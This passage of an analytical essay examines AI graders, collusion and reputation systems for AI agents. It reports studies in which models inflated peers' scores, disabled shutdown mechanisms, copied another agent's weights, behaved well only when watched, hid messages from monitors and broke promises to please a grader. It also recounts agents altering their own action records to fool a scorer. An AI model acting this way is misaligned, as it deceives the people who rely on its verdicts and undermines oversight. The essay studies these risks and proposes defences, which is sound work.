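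This similarity limited the benefit of letting a decision model handle the cases it was confident about and sending the rest to a language model. With the cheaper language models, this arrangement was never more than 2.7 points more accurate than the best single grader, even with the most favourable threshold for each set of work. It often saved a lot of money, since the language models cost at least 16 times as much to run as the decision models. The Decider was trained partly on data labelled by a model closely related to one of the language models, which could explain some of the overlap, but Jev's training data is secret.

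Asking graders to reason for longer has mixed results. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that longer reasoning made models less likely to prefer their own wrong answers, but Roytburg and colleagues found no consistent benefit once they added their control. In Kohli's panel, step-by-step reasoning made the graders more alike, raising the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46.

Calibration against human labels has better evidence. Li and colleagues tested remedies on pairs of answers that people had already judged, using GPT-4 to grade models trained on its text. GPT-4 wrongly chose the related model's answer 17.8 percentage points more often than it wrongly chose the other answer. Calibrating its scores on a separate set of examples cut this gap to 7.3 points. Telling GPT-4 to be impartial did not reduce the gap, and neither did paraphrasing the answers.

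Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating each combination of grader and subject separately. In the earlier example, the testing company would learn from human labels that its grader passes 10% of D's wrong answers and 30% of B's. The Rogan–Gladen correction would then recover the true accuracies of 70% for D and 65% for B. If the company used the average false-pass rate of 20% for both, it would estimate D at 66% and B at 69%, leaving them in the wrong order and slightly further apart than their uncorrected scores.

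Separate calibration takes less work than it sounds, because people can mark one sample of each agent's work and compare every grader's verdicts with those marks. A company with five graders and twenty agents would have 100 pairs to calibrate but only twenty samples to mark. The company would still need to mark a new sample whenever a developer changed the model behind an agent.

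## Collusion between graders and the models they grade

If people mark a sample of an agent's work, their marks show how often a grader passes bad work, but not whether the grader shares the agent's mistakes or favours the agent. To find out, the testing company has to keep the work the same and vary the circumstances under which the grader sees it.

### Three forms of collusion

Suppose model A keeps passing agent C's faulty insurance claims. A and C may have agreed on this by exchanging messages, openly or in code. They may instead have coordinated without messages, because each could predict what the other would do. For example, two copies of one model might each work out that they would benefit from being lenient if the other is lenient too. Or A may favour C without C's knowledge, as in self-preference.

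| Form | Evidence that would distinguish it from correlated error |
|---|---|
| Agreed by communication | False passes fall when the two models lose the channel they share |
| Reached without communication | False passes rise when the grader expects the subject to grade it in return |
| One-sided favouring | False passes change with the subject's name, history or fate |

Each test needs identical work in both conditions, and none is perfect. A company could try to block coded messages by having an unrelated model rewrite C's answers before A sees them. But rewriting also reduced a bias that involved no messages, which Li and colleagues found in graders scoring models trained on the graders' own text.

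People disagree about whether collusion has to be secret. *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like* (2026), a forum post, argues that the word has no meaning apart from what people want, while a reply to it defines collusion as a secret agreement. Their test case is an incident in which OpenAI's internal agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents had built a message board that nobody asked for and used it to help each other. According to the discussion, investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, found that the agents had altered records of their own actions to fool an automated scorer but had rarely tried to hide from people. Someone who relied on that scorer would have been misled whether or not the agents hid from people, so secrecy is a poor test for collusion when models vouch for other models.

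### The argument that capable models will collude

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has argued that anyone who can't achieve a goal safely with one AI shouldn't expect to do so with several. Paul Christiano disagrees, but in *On heterogeneous objectives* (2015) he gives a careful version of the argument that AIs would collude. In his example, two agents each have a chance to steal a cookie every day. A successful theft is worth 1 point. If the other agent interferes, it gets the point and the thief loses 2.

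Two patient agents can keep stealing cookies indefinitely, even though each gains by stopping the other. If both steal and neither interferes, each earns 1 point a day, compared with nothing if neither steals. An agent that breaks this arrangement by stopping the other's theft earns 2 points that day, one for stopping the theft and one for its own. If doing so ends the arrangement for good, the agent comes out ahead only if it gives tomorrow's points less than half the weight of today's.

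With false passes in place of cookies, the argument needs five premises:

1. Both models do better if both are lenient than if both are strict.
2. Each chooses its verdicts for their later consequences, as well as for the score it gets on the verdict itself.
3. Each has grounds to expect the other to keep its side of the arrangement.
4. The designers have not blocked every route by which such expectations can form.
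5. No other party will expose the arrangement.

Christiano shows why the fourth premise is hard to rule out. If the designers let the agents meet only once, the agents may still be able to make binding commitments. If they can't make commitments, they may read each other's reasoning, and if they can't do that, one may be able to simulate the other. Each safeguard closes one route to collusion, and nobody has a complete list of the routes.

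His reply attacks the second premise. Developers usually train models with stochastic gradient descent, which makes many small changes to a model, each of which lowers its loss (a measure of error) on the current example. Let B_i be the input in round *i*, *f*_i the model at that point and ℓ the loss. For a well-behaved class of problems, called convex, any fixed alternative model *f*′ satisfies

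Σ ℓ(*f*_i(B_i), B_i) ≤ Σ ℓ(*f*′(B_i), B_i) + *R*,

where *R* grows more slowly than the number of rounds. A grader that let bad work through today in return for a favour tomorrow would have a higher total loss than an alternative that failed the bad work, even if the alternative received the same inputs. Training therefore pushes the grader away from such bargains.

This is a good reason to train graders on one verdict at a time, but it doesn't guarantee that they won't collude. Training a large neural network is not a convex problem, and Christiano sets that difficulty aside. The result also applies only to the loss the developer measures. If that loss comes from another lenient grader, training will reward leniency. And training a model to achieve results over a long task rewards it for taking later consequences into account.

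### The reply from diversity

Drexler (2019) disputes the later premises in *Reframing Superintelligence*, arguing that designers can make collusion fail, even among systems far more capable than people, by using many models with different histories and opposed tasks. He would also restrict communication between the models, have each make a single decision with no memory of earlier ones, and withhold information about the wider situation. His *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) applies this approach to whole organisations, in which some models propose plans, others compete to find faults in them, people choose among the plans, and further models oversee the work.

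The proposal is strong because one honest critic can be enough to expose a bad plan. Suppose five critics review such a plan and each has a 30% chance of exposing it. The chance that at least one exposes it is 83% (1 − 0.7⁵) if they decide independently, but only 30% if they all reason alike and make the same choice. The calculation also assumes that people believe a lone critic when the other four have approved the plan.

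Today's models may not be diverse enough to guard against collusion. Kohli found that even models from different companies share many mistakes. Shared mistakes do not prove shared aims, but similar training could produce both. Designers can still give models opposed tasks and limit their contact. Drexler considers this practical because companies already have other reasons to do it.

The clinic's chain has almost none of these protections. One grader judges B and one assistant recommends C, so collusion at either link requires the cooperation of only one vouching model. B also deals with the same agents repeatedly and can see their records. Drexler argues that a safe arrangement exists, but a company has to build it before it can claim the benefit.

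### Graders that protect other models

Experiments with current models mostly show one-sided favouring, in which the grader favours the model it grades without needing its cooperation or anything in return. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, in situations where doing the assigned job would lead to another model's shutdown. In one scenario, the model graded an agent's financial results for a year, which showed steady losses. The company's guidelines called for a C, which would lead to the agent's shutdown. In another, the model scored 20 of an agent's outputs against a benchmark, knowing that the company would retire the agent if the score was too low. The researchers had designed the outputs to fail.

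The models also had a record of their past dealings with the agent, summarised as a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10. All eight protected other agents at least sometimes, including agents that had been uncooperative, and did so more often for cooperative ones. The highest rate was 99%, but the behaviours included disabling the shutdown mechanism and copying the agent's weights to another server, so it does not estimate how often graders inflate scores. Some models openly refused to do the task, which is inconvenient but does not mislead anyone who relies on the verdict.

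*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication with five of the models, confirmed the direction of the effect in most scenarios but not its size. Results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original, while some for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. Gemini's results also changed when the original team reran it with the same settings. Both studies used GPT-4.1-mini to extract the scores from the transcripts, so the findings on inflated scores also depend on a model reading the transcripts correctly. The replicators checked 50 of these readings by hand.

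In the replication, the researchers also tested four models with the agent replaced by a human employee who would be fired after a low score. They found no significant difference in how strongly the models protected the two, which makes loyalty among AIs an unlikely explanation. The models may be reluctant to harm someone they have worked with, although the experiments did not test this. If so, hiding the consequences of a low score might remove the bias, but choosing a grader from a rival company would not.

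Correlated error cannot easily explain the inflated scores, because both studies subtracted a baseline when calculating them. Kimi K2.5's written reasoning is further evidence against that explanation. When the model protected another agent, it noted the conflict with its instructions and gave a reason for going ahead in 99% of its reasoning, as classified by GPT-4.1-mini.

In the Qwen3.5 family, from 2 billion to 397 billion parameters, larger models generally protected other models less. More reasoning increased protection in Gemini 3 Flash but reduced it in GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5. Across published versions of OLMo-3-7B from several stages of training, total protection hardly changed, but later versions copied weights less often and more often behaved well only when they believed someone was watching. Testing only for copied weights would have made it seem that training had largely solved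 the problem.

Dawn Song, a Berkeley computer scientist who worked on the original study, told Fortune that peer preservation was "not mentioned in the prompt at all" (*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, 2026). But the researchers did include a peer model, a shared history and a threat of shutdown, which an ordinary grading prompt would not contain. The OpenAI agents' message board is stronger evidence of what models do without such a set-up, although those agents were helping each other against a scorer rather than grading.

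### Messages that an overseer cannot see

Models would need a communication channel to agree to collude, and ordinary text can provide one. *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani et al., 2024) analyses how agents could use steganography, which hides a message inside an innocent one. According to the survey *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), Motwani and colleagues showed that language models could exchange hidden messages through small changes of wording while an equally capable model monitored them. The models had no special training for this. Larger models did it better, and success rates rose further when the sender and receiver shared knowledge that the overseer lacked.

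A subject could signal its grader with a single agreed phrase that means "pass this" and looks like a habit of style. If the two models share a secret random key, the hidden message can be statistically undetectable, so closer reading would not reveal it. Rewriting the subject's answer would destroy a code based on wording, but a code based on substance, such as the choice of example, could survive, and the rewriting might introduce mistakes.

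Models can hide messages, so this form of collusion is possible, but that doesn't show that graders and subjects engage in it. A useful experiment would give both models a reason to collude, let them find their own code, and measure whether false passes increased.

### Subjects that aim at the grader's approval

A subject can also exploit a grader that is trying to be fair. During training, a model may learn to produce whatever it believes the grader rewards, which researchers call reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards good work, this looks the same as trying to do good work. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two:

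1. Write thousands of documents, such as memos and news articles, about a fictional world in which the grader prefers one behaviour and the developer prefers the opposite.
2. Train one copy of the model on these documents, and another copy on a set with the preferences reversed.
3. Give both copies the same tasks and compare how often each shows the behaviour.

The documents describe only what the grader and the developer want, never how models behave, so the copies have no example to imitate. The measure is

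gap = logit *R*₁ − logit *R*₂, where logit *R* = ln(*R* / (1 − *R*)).

*R*₁ is how often the behaviour appears in the copy that believes the grader wants it, and *R*₂ is how often it appears in the other copy. A positive gap means that the model favours what it believes the grader wants.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that had no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could then finish the job only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

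| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 0.75 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The later model's honesty depended far more on what it thought the grader wanted. Harmless choices of coding style showed a similar trend. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Their choices in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed comparatively little.

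The method also picked out models that other researchers had trained in a way that led them to cheat on coding tests. This training raised the average shift towards the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. When Højmark and colleagues trained models to please a known party, the method usually identified that party, although a model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests.

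The evidence for a rise during training comes from one run, mostly on short programming tasks, and the versions tested were not the o3 that OpenAI released. Implanting the beliefs is also artificial, but some models show signs of grader awareness without it. The paper cites Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected such signs in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it.

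For the clinic, reward-seeking makes both A's verdict on B and B's verdict on C less reliable. If B learned to produce what A passes, A's verdict is poor evidence about any of B's work that A does not grade. When B judges C, it may give whatever recommendation it predicts A would approve, so A's preferences could determine which agent the clinic hires.

### Who pays the voucher

The people who run a grader have incentives too. Credit-rating agencies, which assess how likely borrowers are to repay their bonds, are a well-known example. Since the 1970s, the largest agencies have mainly charged the borrowers rather than the investors who rely on the ratings. A borrower that expects a poor rating can go to another agency, so a strict agency risks losing business.

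Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage-backed securities that they later downgraded sharply. Payment from the issuers was probably not the only reason, because the agencies had also underestimated how many mortgages would fail at the same time. It is difficult to say how much damage came from the conflict of interest and how much from the honest error.

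A developer that pays for its own certificate can choose among graders, which can help an unfit agent pass even if every grader is honest. Suppose that each of three graders independently passes an unfit agent 20% of the time. A developer that tries all three and publishes only the best result will get a pass 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, of the time. If the graders all make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 20%. Diversity among graders is useful when all of them must approve, but it makes certificates less reliable when the developer can pick one.

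The testing company might also respond to this pressure without any change in model A, by choosing a more lenient grader, loosening the rubric or lowering the pass mark. Requiring developers to publish every test they commission would expose shopping for a favorable verdict, and having someone else assign the grader would prevent it. Charging customers would align the company's interests with theirs, but any customer could wait for another to pay and then use the same verdict.

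### Scoring one grader against another

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) showed how to reward graders for honesty without knowing the right answers. Its method, peer prediction, uses one grader's report to predict another's and pays the first grader according to how good the prediction was.

In their example, adapted here to agents, half of the agents are fit. A grader gets a good impression of 85% of the fit agents and 45% of the unfit ones, or 65% overall. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a second grader gets a good impression of an agent is 0.71 if grader A's impression was good and 0.54 if it was bad.

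Rewarding A for agreeing with the second grader would fail. Even when A's own impression is bad, the second grader is more likely than not to report "good", so A would do best to report "good" every time. Peer prediction instead scores A by the natural logarithm of the probability that A's report implied for the second grader's actual report. For example, a "bad" report from A implies a probability of 0.54 that the second grader will report "good", so if the second grader does, A scores ln 0.54. The table gives A's expected score when the second grader is honest.

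| A's impression | A reports "good" | A reports "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Good | −0.60 | −0.66 |
| Bad | −0.75 | −0.69 |

A does best by telling the truth in both cases. Honesty is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning nobody can gain by changing only their own behaviour. The scores are negative, but the company can add a constant to turn them into payments, and multiply them so that looking carefully at the work is worth the effort.

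However, the method has other equilibria besides honesty. If the second grader says "good" about everything, A scores ln 0.71 = −0.34 by saying "good" and ln 0.54 = −0.62 by saying "bad", so A should also say "good" about everything. Each grader then scores −0.34, which is better than the average of about −0.63 when both are honest, even though their verdicts carry no information. Saying "bad" about everything is also an equilibrium, but it scores lower than honesty. Two models that reason alike might both settle on "good" without communicating.

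The company can remove the extra payment by balancing its budget. Miller and colleagues charge each grader the amount that another grader earned, which requires at least three graders and some care over who is charged for whom. If every grader reports "good", the charges cancel the payments and each grader nets zero, which is also the average for honest graders of equal skill. But the uninformative equilibrium remains, and it still lets graders avoid the effort of looking at the work.

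Shared mistakes are another problem, because the method assumes that graders' impressions are independent given an agent's true quality. If two graders both overrate confident but wrong answers, their impressions will predict each other very well, and the company will pay both for honest but mistaken reports.

Miller and colleagues also found that incentives can break down when raters report one after another and each is scored against the next. The last rater has no later report to be scored against, so its report may be worthless. That removes the incentive for the rater before it to report honestly, and so on back to the first. Adding someone to rate the ratings would only create the same problem one level up. They suggest having the last few raters report at the same time and scoring them against each other in a loop.

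### Hidden names and planted answers

Blind grading withholds the information a grader would need to favour an agent. The testing company can remove the agent's name and developer, as it would to prevent self-preference. The peer-preservation experiments suggest that it should also hide the agent's history with the grader and the consequences of a low score. A grader can mark 20 outputs without knowing the pass mark or what happens to an agent that misses it. Blinding is harder for a recommender such as B, whose job is to know the agents' histories.

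The company can test for favouritism by planting items whose correct answers it already knows. This also avoids the uninformative equilibria. As Miller and colleagues note, a centre with independent information can pay raters according to how well they predict that information. A grader that says "good" about everything will lose money on every planted fault.

To test A for favouritism towards C, the company could prepare 200 faulty claims, present a random half as C's work and the rest as a stranger's, and tell A that C faces withdrawal if it fails. Suppose A passes 30 of the 100 claims under C's name and 10 of the other 100. The difference is 20 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 9 to 31. Because the names were assigned at random, shared mistakes would affect both groups about equally and can't easily explain the gap.

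The test fails if the grader can tell which items are planted. In one of Potter and colleagues' scenarios, some models graded accurately only when told that people were monitoring them. Højmark and colleagues saw models recognise a test and choose the answer they expected to be rewarded. Planted claims should therefore look like everyday work. The testing company could use real claims that an insurer has already settled, as long as the outcomes were never public and the grader could not have seen them in training.

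## Cheap identities and the limits they set on reputation

Planted claims can show that a grader favours agent C, but they would not have helped B, which counted forty endorsements that all came from C's developer. Anyone who counts opinions risks counting one source more than once, whether the opinions are customer reviews, panel votes or approvals from two graders who must both agree.

### Why strangers cannot prove that they are separate

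Keeping copies of a company's files on five computers doesn't protect them from a dishonest operator who runs all five. Redundancy depends on the parties being distinct, as Douceur pointed out in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), which introduced the term "Sybil attack". He asked how a computer that knows others only through their messages could tell that two of them are separate. It can rely on a trusted authority, its own tests or what other computers tell it. Douceur's results concern what is possible without the authority.

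A test has to set a task that two parties can do and one cannot. For example, the computer could send each stranger a different puzzle that takes an ordinary machine ten minutes to solve, and accept only answers that arrive within ten minutes. Other tests could use storage space or the capacity of a connection. All of them have two limits:

- A party with ρ times the resources of the weakest legitimate participant can pass as ρ participants.
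- The tests have to run at the same time. Otherwise a party can pass under one name on Monday, use the same machine to pass under another on Tuesday, and carry on like this indefinitely.

A test can therefore make false identities harder to create, but it can't rule them out. That may not be enough, because some attacks need very few. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that an attack on anonymity in Tor, a network for private communication, takes only two identities.

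Vouching lets a registry admit agents without testing them, but it can also let one developer add many untested agents. Suppose a registry accepts any agent that three existing members endorse. A developer who gets three agents through the entrance test can have them endorse as many more as they like. Requiring ten endorsements only means the developer has to get ten agents through the test first.

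Vouching can fail even when every voucher is honest. Suppose the registry has 300 honest members, who each test newcomers whenever they choose. A developer with a single machine can present a different identity to each group of three members. Each identity passes three tests and collects three endorsements, so the registry accepts 100 identities from one machine.

Douceur argues that ruling all this out requires every party to have nearly the same resources, every test to happen at once across the whole system, and more parties to vouch for an identity than there are dishonest parties. He considers these conditions unrealistic in a large system. His argument depends on the assumption that nobody has outside knowledge of who is who. Many systems do have such knowledge, though not explicitly. For example, a system that identifies computers by their internet addresses relies on the organisation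 that allocates the addresses, and a change in how it allocates them could unintentionally remove the protection.

### Whitewashing and the cost of being new

Someone who never uses two identities at once can still benefit from a second one by whitewashing, which means dropping a name with a bad record and returning under a new one. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analyzes how this harms everyone else.

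"The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms" analyses a repeated game with a large population. In each round, players meet in random pairs and choose whether to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each earns 1 point, and if both cheat, neither earns anything. If only one cheats, the cheater earns 2 points and the other player loses 1. After each round, newcomers replace a fraction α of the players. Everyone can see the record attached to every name, but players can take a new name at any time for free.

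If names were permanent, players could cooperate with everyone except those who had misbehaved in the previous round, and the average score would be close to 1. When names are free, a player can cheat, change its name, and have others cooperate with it again. The remedy is to make newcomers "pay their dues". Established players sometimes cheat newcomers without harming their own records, and the newcomers have to cooperate anyway.

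The dues have to outweigh the gain from cheating. A player who cheats gains 1 point now, and with probability 1 − α is still in the game next round, as a newcomer. A newcomer's first round must therefore be worth at least 1 / (1 − α) points less than an established player's. If established players cheat newcomers with probability *q*, the expected scores are

newcomer: 1 − 2*q*(1 − α)

established player: 1 + α*q*.

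The difference is *q*(2 − α), so the smallest sufficient value is *q* = 1 / ((1 − α)(2 − α)), and the average score across all players is 1 − α / (2 − α). The table gives examples for a large population in which mistakes are rare.

| Players leaving each round | How often established players cheat newcomers | Newcomer's score | Established player's score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 52% | −0.01 | 1.01 | 0.990 |
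| 10% | 58% | −0.05 | 1.06 | 0.947 |
| 25% | 76% | −0.14 | 1.19 | 0.857 |

Free names therefore do some harm, but cooperation survives, and the harm is small when players stay for a long time. Real dues can also be milder than being cheated outright. Friedman and Resnick mention eBay sellers who wait for a newcomer's cheque to clear before posting the goods, and playing-card traders who expect the person without a record to send a card first.

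They also prove that no other stable arrangement does noticeably better, assuming there are a few malicious players or occasional mistakes. Without these, players could welcome newcomers and punish them only after a round in which somebody had cheated. With them, somebody in a large population cheats or slips in almost every round, so newcomers would almost always be punished. The size of the dues depends on every round having the same stakes. Dues worth $100 will not deter an agent that sees a chance to steal $10,000.

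An entry fee for each new name would replace the dues without waste, because whoever collects the fee can use the money. But participants differ in how much they mind paying. Friedman and Resnick consider a population in which 10% leave each round and a wealthy player minds a fee only a hundredth as much as a poor one. Deterring the wealthy player would take a fee of about 111 points, but a poor player can expect to earn only about 10 points before leaving, so the poor player would stay out.

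Their other proposal is a once-in-a-lifetime identifier. An intermediary gives each person one certified name for each market and never issues a replacement. People can still use ordinary names, but others will distrust those names, so honest participants choose the certified one and the average score returns to nearly 1. The intermediary doesn't need to know which name belongs to whom. Friedman and Resnick compare the cryptography to an envelope that contains a sheet of carbon paper and a letter stating the applicant's chosen name. The intermediary checks that she has not applied before and signs the sealed envelope, and the carbon paper copies the signature onto the letter. The intermediary still has to know who is applying, so the scheme relies on the kind of authority that Douceur's argument assumes is absent.

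### Beating a score by copying the graph

A registry that can't keep out false identities might look for a score that agents can't improve by creating them. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no useful score of this kind can depend only on the shape of the trust graph. A score that depends only on the graph's shape is called symmetric, because renaming the agents doesn't change the score at any position. Google's PageRank, which ranks web pages by the links between them, is symmetric.

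The proof is short. Suppose a symmetric score ranks agent E above agent C.

1. C's developer registers a new agent for every agent in the graph, including E.
2. The new agents endorse each other in exactly the same pattern as the originals.
3. The graph now has two identical halves with no connection between them. Swapping the halves leaves its shape unchanged, so E and E's copy must have the same score.

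The developer's only agent used to rank below E, but the developer now has one that ranks level with E, without an endorsement from anyone else. Loiseau's lecture slides, *Network Economics* (2016), give a stronger version, in which no symmetric score is safe even if the attacker can add only one identity. These theorems show that every symmetric score fails on some graph, but not that every attack succeeds or that the gain is always large.

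The key assumption is symmetry, and a customer can drop it by computing scores from its own point of view. The clinic could start from the testing company and give credit only to agents connected to that company by a chain of endorsements, as under the rule that DeFigueiredo and colleagues proved safe from outsiders. No such chain leads to the copied half of the graph, so every copy scores zero. There is then no single public ranking, because customers with different starting points will see different scores.

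A personal starting point doesn't prevent all manipulation. If E ranks above C partly because C endorses E, C may be able to overtake E by withdrawing its endorsement. Loiseau therefore lists maximum-flow scores as only partly safe. No false identity can score higher than its creator did, but the creator may still move up the ranking.

### Spending the same trust many times

Limiting each identity's score doesn't limit what many identities can collect together. *Sybil-proof Accounting Mechanisms with Transitive Trust* (Seuken and Parkes, 2014) studied this problem in systems where agents do work for one another, such as file-sharing networks. Agents make unverifiable reports about who has worked for whom, and each agent serves the applicant with the highest score based on those reports.

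Suppose agent J lends the clinic's assistant 10 hours of computing time, and then reports that 1,000 other agents have each lent J 10 hours. If the assistant trusts J's reports completely, each of the 1,000 can get an hour from it. If J invented them all, J has received 1,000 hours for 10, and it could have invented more. Seuken and Parkes call an attack strongly beneficial if the ratio of work received to work done can grow without limit. They prove that a scoring method is open to such an attack if it has four properties:

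- Agents with no recorded work do not affect anyone else's score.
- Scores do not depend on agents' names.
- Agents cannot gain by misreporting the work they did or received.
- Trust is strongly transitive, which means that one agent's reports can earn service for any number of newcomers.

The proof again works by swapping names. If 1,000 genuine agents would get service because J vouched for them, 1,000 invented agents in the same positions would too. The third property means that J's reports can't lower J's own score, so J loses nothing by praising the agents it invented, even though the property seems to protect the system.

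The obvious remedy is to make trust run out as it is used. In one of Seuken and Parkes's designs, each hour of service that the assistant gives on J's recommendation uses up some of the trust J earned, so 10 hours of real work can't support endless referrals. J can still gain a little by inventing one agent. Lowering J's own score whenever someone gets service on J's recommendation would prevent that, but it would also give J a reason not to report other agents' good work. No design can combine honest reporting, some transitive trust and complete protection against false identities, although any two are possible.

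Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, found a mistake in the 2011 version of this theorem. Its proof treated the attacker's work as zero, although the attacker had to do real work to earn the first honest agent's trust. Once that work is counted, inventing a single agent brings only a limited gain for the work done, and the impossibility result no longer holds. It holds again if the scoring method also has the property that connecting a second agent to J never lowers the first agent's score. The 2014 version counts the work and assumes strong transitive trust, an assumption that has much the same effect as this property.

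Stannat and colleagues also give conditions that rule out strongly beneficial attacks. The main one requires agents connected to the same voucher to share the score that one of them could have had alone, so J's 1,000 invented agents would together score no more than a single agent would. This also penalises honest agents, because 1,000 real agents who had helped J would have to share the credit too.

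The guarantee from Stannat and colleagues only requires attackers' gain to be a finite multiple of the work they do, so a system in which attackers received 500 hours for every hour they worked would still qualify. The guarantee also covers only scores, not work. A version of PageRank computed from a personal starting point keeps total scores below a fixed limit, but Stannat and colleagues cite research showing that attackers can still extract unlimited work from it.

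All these attacks work because reporters lose nothing by making a favourable report. Seuken and Parkes contrast this with credit networks, which, like the Trust* scheme, make agents liable for those they vouch for. J would then owe the 1,000 hours itself, so it would gain nothing by inventing agents.

Resnick and Sami (2009), in *Sybilproof transitive trust protocols*, found that making those who vouch bear the risk can itself reduce trust. In their model, each party keeps a trust account for each of the others, and the balance has to cover whatever it might lose in dealing with that party. The clinic can deal with C through B if the balances along the chain are large enough. Resnick and Sami prove that any protocol that is safe against false identities will sometimes reduce the total amount of trust, even when the dealings are profitable on average.

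An example shows where the friction comes from. Suppose a job that C does for the clinic gains $100 with probability 0.6 and loses $100 with probability 0.4, for an average profit of $20. If the job fails, the clinic lowers its trust in B by $100 and B lowers its trust in C by $100. If the job succeeds, the clinic can raise its trust by $100, but B can't safely do the same. For all B knows, the clinic and C are one party that has invented a success in order to win B's trust. The average change in total trust is

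0.6 × $100 − 0.4 × $200 = −$20.

If the clinic already trusted C directly, the average change would be a gain of $20. Indirect trust is therefore useful for starting a relationship, but a market may exhaust indirect trust by using it for everything.

This model assumes that the clinic can see whether a job went well, which Seuken and Parkes cite as a difference from their own model. A clinic might not learn for months that an insurer has rejected its claims, and C could do many more jobs in the meantime.

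### When the parties are models

These results predate markets of AI agents, which put more strain on several of their assumptions, most obviously that participants have similar resources. If a test is designed for an agent running on one processor, a developer that rents 1,000 processors can pass it 1,000 times. Traupman, a computer scientist who worked on reputation systems, describes another common barrier, which requires new users to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. The legitimate members of an agent registry are programs, so the registry can't exclude programs and would have to test the people behind them instead.

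Honest principals may also run thousands of agents. Douceur assumes that an honest party presents one identity, so any extra identity is counterfeit. But a hospital group can legitimately run a separate agent for each ward, and limiting it to one would make no sense. A registry that tied each agent to a verified principal, as Reid and colleagues suggest, could allow any number of agents but count their endorsements once per principal.

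Even that would not make the endorsers as independent as redundancy requires. *Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) reports that most of the products in a 2025 index of AI agents rely on three families of models (GPT, Claude and Gemini). Forty endorsements from unrelated companies could therefore all come from the same model. Douceur's problem would be solved, but the shared mistakes that Kohli measured on panels of graders would remain.

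An agent could also build up an excellent record in a few hours by completing thousands of tiny jobs, then betray a customer on one large job. Hu and colleagues call this "speed washing". A customer can reduce the danger by weighting past jobs by their value, so that 5,000 jobs worth a few cents each count for little when deciding whether to trust the agent with one worth $10,000.

### The argument from changeable agents

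An agent can keep its name while its operator replaces the model, which is how B's certificate for C became outdated in an earlier example. The operator can also change the instructions, the tools or the stored memory. Hu and colleagues argue that this makes reputation unworkable for AI agents. In their account, a reputation system has to predict behaviour and also give the rated party a reason to behave well. They list eight preconditions for this:

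- The rated party persists.
- Its past behaviour predicts its future behaviour.
- The same parties meet repeatedly.
- Both the party and the community remember what happened.
- Others can observe its behaviour.
- Bad ratings hurt it.
- New identities are costly.
- Others learn from seeing it punished.

People meet these conditions, at least roughly, because each person has one body that lasts, suffers and can't be copied. According to Hu and colleagues, agents built on language models do not meet them, and an operator can exploit this by changing what is behind a well-rated name, abandoning a badly rated name and starting again, or copying a well-rated agent's behaviour and running a modified version elsewhere.

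Changing what is behind the name is probably the most serious of the three. Suppose C has done 200 jobs without a failure, and its operator then switches to a cheaper model that fails half the time. After 20 more jobs, C's record shows 210 successes out of 220, or 95%. A customer would have to look at just the last 20 jobs to see that the rate is now 50%. Hu and colleagues point out that the ERC-8004 standard ties an agent's record to a wallet address, whatever software is behind it. Copying seems less dangerous, since the copy starts without a record and customers have no reason to trust it unless they recognise its behaviour.

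Punishing an agent is also difficult because a bad review doesn't change the model's weights. An operator could add a note about the punishment to the model's instructions, and the model might apologize and promise to improve, but the effect would end when the operator removed the note. Deleting the agent achieves little if the operator can start an identical one seconds later. Hu and colleagues conclude that people should constrain and monitor agents instead of trying to build reputations for them.

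Hu and colleagues overstate two mathematical results. Friedman and Resnick's theorem shows that a good deal of cooperation survives when names are free, with an average score of about 95% of the maximum when a tenth of the players leave each round, but Hu and colleagues write that it proved cooperation collapses. They also say that no reputation function for agents can be safe against false identities, but Cheng and Friedman's result covers only symmetric scores.

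The best reply is that reputation only has to bind the operator, not the model. A restaurant's reputation can survive a change of cook because the owner loses money if the new one is bad. Similarly, the company that runs C remembers C's bad reviews, loses customers because of them and can replace the model if it performs badly. Hu and colleagues accept that holding operators responsible works while operators are identifiable. They expect it to fail as agents hire other agents, until the nominal operator has little control or no operator exists. That may happen, but the clinic can refuse to deal with any agent that has no accountable operator. Hu and colleagues also concede that large deposits could make false identities unprofitable, although the deposits would exclude poorer developers, as Friedman and Resnick's entry fee does.

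Reputation can also be useful when it doesn't motivate anyone. Friedman and Resnick distinguish reputation as a reason to behave well from reputation as a sign of skill, and only the first requires the rated party to care about its reputation. A model with fixed weights can't learn from punishment between updates, but its fixed weights should also make its record a better guide to its future work, as long as its instructions, tools and memory stay the same too. The record should therefore belong to a particular configuration and start over when that configuration changes. Hu and colleagues propose this, with cryptographic proof of what is running, so their argument is much stronger against records attached to a name than against records in general.

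This reply does not address a model that behaves well on small jobs or when it detects a test but badly when more is at stake, because the model's configuration is the same in both cases.

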